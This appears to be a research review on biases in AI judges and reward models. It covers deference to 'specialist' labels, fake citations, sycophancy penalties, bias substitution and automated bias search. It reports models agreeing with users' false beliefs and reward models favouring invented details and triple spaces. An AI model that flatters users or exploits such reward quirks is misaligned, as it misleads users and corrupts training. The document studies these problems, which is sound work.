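In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, Tang and Lin (2026) separated the effect of the expert label from the effect of disagreement. Five models answered 1,989 questions in medicine, science and law, each with a passage of evidence. The researchers then told the models that either another assistant or an assistant specialised in the subject disagreed, and asked again. When told that a specialist disagreed, all five models became less accurate, by 1.9 to 16.1 percentage points.

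A model that reconsiders its answers gains accuracy only if it changes the right ones. Let a be the share of first answers that are correct, h the share of correct answers the model changes, and b the share of wrong answers it changes. Accuracy rises only if:

b / h > a / (1 − a)

In one test, GPT-4o-mini got 91.8% of its first answers right, so revising them could raise its accuracy only if it changed wrong answers more than 11 times as readily as correct ones. After a specialist argued for the opposite answer, it changed 70.0% of the wrong answers and 27.7% of the correct ones, a ratio of only 2.5, and its accuracy fell by 19.7 percentage points.

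The label itself had a smaller and less consistent effect. In the main experiment, GPT-4o-mini changed its answer 6.9 percentage points more often when the other assistant was a specialist, and ended up 5.2 points less accurate. Gemini 2.0 Flash changed its answer slightly less often and became more accurate. In the cleanest comparison, where both assistants were given the same argument, the specialist label led three models to side with the other assistant 4.4 to 5.6 points more often. For four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8, the average increase was 2.0 points. These estimates are too uncertain to show that the bias is shrinking.

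The models also responded to information about reliability. When Tang and Lin added that the specialist might be wrong, the share of answers that Claude Sonnet 4 changed fell from 7.8% to 1.4%. The warning would probably have had little effect on a model that deferred blindly to titles.

### Do fake citations fool AI judges?

The models in those experiments answered questions. Zhou and colleagues instead tested judges on the labeller's task of comparing two answers. They took pairs that people had already compared and had a language model add citations or appeals to authority to the worse answer and remove them from the better one. Then they counted how often a judge that had originally chosen correctly switched to the worse answer.

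Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched in 3.1% of cases, GPT-3.5 Turbo in 28.2%, and Prometheus, a small model trained specifically as a judge, in 62.5%. Two recent reward models from Skywork switched in about 3.5%. Developers who want to reduce prestige bias therefore have good reason to test a judge before using it.

The low figures may slightly understate the judges' bias. The researchers kept a pair only if another strong model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, still chose the better answer after the changes, which removed some of the pairs most likely to fool a strong judge. But a judge can also switch answers without being biased. Across the benchmark's 12 biases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched from right to wrong 384 times and from wrong to right 291 times, so many of its switches could have been noise. People didn't judge the altered pairs, so we can't tell whether the best AI judges do better than labellers.

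Hou and colleagues compared AI judges with people, using existing votes on scientific answers. All four AI judges preferred more diverse citations, and did so more strongly than the human voters did. On the SciArena votes, a lead of one standard deviation in citation diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 5.2 to 7.5 percentage points with the AI judges, compared with 1.8 points with people. The judges disagreed about the number of citations. One, also from Skywork, penalised extra citations much more than people did, while two had no clear preference. In the ResearchQA data, people penalised mismatched references, but the AI judges showed no comparable penalty.

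The people could open the cited papers and the AI judges couldn't, which may explain part of the difference. Hou and colleagues therefore also altered the reference lists while leaving the answers unchanged. Scrambling the words in the titles or changing the publication years made every judge 5.9 to 20.1 points less likely to choose the answer. Swapping the references' web addresses lowered its chances by only 2.0 to 4.0 points. False past years lowered them more than future years did, although a future date is a more obvious sign of a fake. The judges detected problems with the references, but they don't seem to have reasoned carefully about whether the papers could exist.

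### Do AI judges prefer familiar text?

Nik Khah and Bahreini cite earlier research in which AI judges gave higher scores than people did to text the judges could easily predict. If preference training teaches models to favour such text, typicality bias could reinforce itself. Labellers' choices would make a model's writing more predictable, and the same model, used as a judge, would then reward predictable writing in the next model.

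The two researchers tested this with the same two model families whose stories had become more predictable after training. A model from each stage of training compared 200 pairs of stories written by the other family. When the models were asked which story was better, no trained judge's estimated preference for the more predictable story was even one percentage point higher than its base model's. The data can't rule out an increase of about 5 points for the pairs that differed most.

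This doesn't show that AI judges are free of familiarity bias. Before any further training, the OLMo-2 base model favoured predictable stories by about 2.6 points on an average pair. In that family, the preference more likely came from the text the model first learned from than from the labels. The experiment covered only small models and ten story prompts. Each pair also mixed stories from different stages of training, so differences in quality could have hidden a change in preference.

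Training did make the judges more sensitive to length and to the order of the stories when they were asked which story was more creative. One Zephyr judge chose a scrambled version of a story over the original 87% of the time. It could tell the two versions apart when asked which was better, so it may have taken "creative" to mean "unusual". Developers who replace labellers with AI judges still have to test how they word the question.

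### Retraining the reward model on edited examples

The alternative is to keep the labels as they are and correct the reward model. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* describes a method that starts with pairs of answers where neither has the unwanted feature, such as jargon. A language model adds jargon to the losing answer, and the new pair goes into the training data with the same winner. After enough of these examples, the reward model should stop scoring answers higher for using jargon.

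After this extra training, reward models disagreed with people on 32.5% of the test pairs, down from 39.4%, though the improvement was uneven. Their scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Flattery | +3.8 |
| Lists | +4.7 |

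The method trains the reward model to associate a feature with worse answers. This helped with jargon and vagueness, which the reward models had favored far more than people did. It overcorrected for lists and flattery, because the models had not favored those more than people did. Adding the feature to as many winning answers as losing ones might avoid this by teaching the reward model to ignore the feature.

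Warnings would be harder to handle because a relevant warning should raise an answer's score. Engineers would need to add irrelevant warnings to losing answers and keep relevant ones in winning answers, so somebody would still have to decide which warnings are relevant. The researchers also didn't train a chatbot against the repaired reward models, so nobody knows how much the repair would change its behaviour.

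### The smallest penalty that stops an increase

Shapira and colleagues propose a more precise repair for agreement with users' false beliefs. The reward model stays as it is, and engineers subtract a fixed amount, λ, from the score of every answer that agrees with the false belief. They prove that the smallest penalty that prevents such answers from becoming more common is:

λ = max(0, (1/β) × log(m₁ / m₀))

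As in the earlier formulas, β is the optimisation pressure, and m₁ and m₀ are the average training weights of answers with and without the feature. If m₁ is no larger than m₀, training wouldn't make the feature more common, and the penalty is zero. Otherwise, the penalty brings the feature's share back to exactly what it was in the base model. The penalty changes as little as possible, in the sense that relative probabilities stay as ordinary training would have made them, both among answers with the feature and among those without it.

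In the earlier example, warnings had a bonus of 0.20 that was unrelated to quality. The ratio m₁/m₀ is then exp(0.20β), so the penalty λ is 0.20 at any β, and the share of answers with warnings stays at 20%. But suppose answers with warnings also score 0.30 higher because they are better. The formula then gives a penalty of 0.50, which cancels the deserved 0.30 as well as the bias. Holding a feature at its original level makes sense for agreement with false beliefs, which should never increase, but for warnings it makes sense only if the base model already gave the right number of them.

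The penalty also needs a reliable detector. Agreement can be implicit, for instance when an answer accepts the premise of a question, and even a person may struggle to tell neutrality from mild support. If the detector misses some cases, training can increase those cases without incurring the penalty. Suppose it misses one in five warnings, so that undetected warnings make up 4% of the base model's answers. With β at 10 and a penalty of 0.20 on detected warnings, undetected warnings grow to about 24% of answers, and warnings overall rise from 20% to 36%.

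Shapira and colleagues didn't test their penalty in training. They cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when a reward model picked the best of several answers. That is encouraging, but a model can't learn new wording that escapes the detector when the reward model only picks among finished answers.

### When one bias replaces another

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) raises the main objection to repairs of this kind. Features of an answer tend to occur together, so reducing the reward for one also changes how often others appear. This applies to even the smallest penalty.

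Suppose half of a base model's answers are long, and that 60% of the long answers and 20% of the short ones contain a hedge such as "I may be wrong", so 40% of all answers contain one. The reward model adds 0.2 for a long answer and subtracts 0.2 for a hedge. With β at 5, training reduces the share of answers with hedges to 26%. If engineers remove the bonus for length, the share falls further, to 20%, because the model now gives more short answers, which contain hedges less often. Removing the length bonus therefore makes the model sound more certain, even though the penalty for hedging hasn't changed.

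Lamparth and colleagues observed a similar pattern in a real model. They trained a small version of Llama 3.2 against a Skywork reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. They repeated each version four times. The table compares no penalty with the 8-point penalty.

| Measure | No penalty | Heaviest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
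| Confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer gets more confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at the original model's level, so the penalty caused the change in both. Multiple-choice accuracy stayed the same, so a company that checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have considered the fix a success.

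It is less certain that the extra confidence caused the loss of accuracy. Confidence rose by only 0.04, and a model under pressure to be brief may also leave out reasoning it needs. Under the heaviest penalty, saving 100 tokens was worth nearly as much as a clear improvement in quality, because the same reward model scored better answers about 9 points above worse ones on average in Zhou and colleagues' benchmark. A gentler penalty might do much less harm.

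Published repairs can also hide problems. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined one that removes the link between reward and length. On one set of prompts, the average strength of the correlation across five reward models fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest models now favoured shorter ones. On mathematics problems, all five favoured longer answers, and accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points with one of them.

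Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can reliably tell a successful repair from a harmful one. Two companies could repair the same reward model in the same way and get identical test results, but if their base models write different kinds of answers, one repair may succeed while the other replaces one bias with another. The proof holds even if the testers know the true quality of every answer in the set, because the trained chatbot will write answers that aren't in it.

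They propose testing the answers a model gives after it has been trained on the repaired reward, or the answers the reward selects as the best of several. Researchers should measure the answers' true quality, along with at least their length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeat the test with two unrelated base models. They should also report whether the repair changed the overall spread of the scores, since doubling every score has the same effect as doubling the optimisation pressure. None of the 30 published repair studies the team reviewed reported enough to rule out substitution.

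Researchers can detect a new bias only if they measure the right feature. If labellers like warnings because they make an answer look competent, a penalty on warnings could lead to more citations or a firmer tone instead, and researchers who tracked only length and sycophancy would miss the change.

### Searching for unknown biases

An automated search could suggest what else to measure. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had a language model study answers and their scores and propose features the reward model might favour. Other models rewrote answers to add or remove each feature. The search kept features that raised the reward but made an AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, less likely to prefer the answer. It then tried variations on them.

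When the researchers applied this search to a leading Skywork reward model, they found 17 candidate biases and confirmed 10 on new prompts. For answers about politics, the search started with spelling mistakes, moved on to repeated words and eventually found that the reward model gave higher scores to answers with triple spaces between words. For questions about events that never happened, the researchers followed up a lead from the search by testing invented details directly. Adding plausible false details raised the score by 2.5 points on average, although the AI judge chose those answers only 16% of the time.

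Few people would think to test for triple spaces, so the search can find biases that a fixed list would miss. Not all of them will matter in practice. A base model almost never puts three spaces between words, so training has little to reinforce. Invented details are a more serious concern because language models produce them readily.

The search also relies on the AI judge to identify faults. If the judge and the reward model both favour unnecessary warnings or famous sources, the search will discard those features as harmless. Finding these shared biases would require another standard, such as experts' ratings of accuracy.
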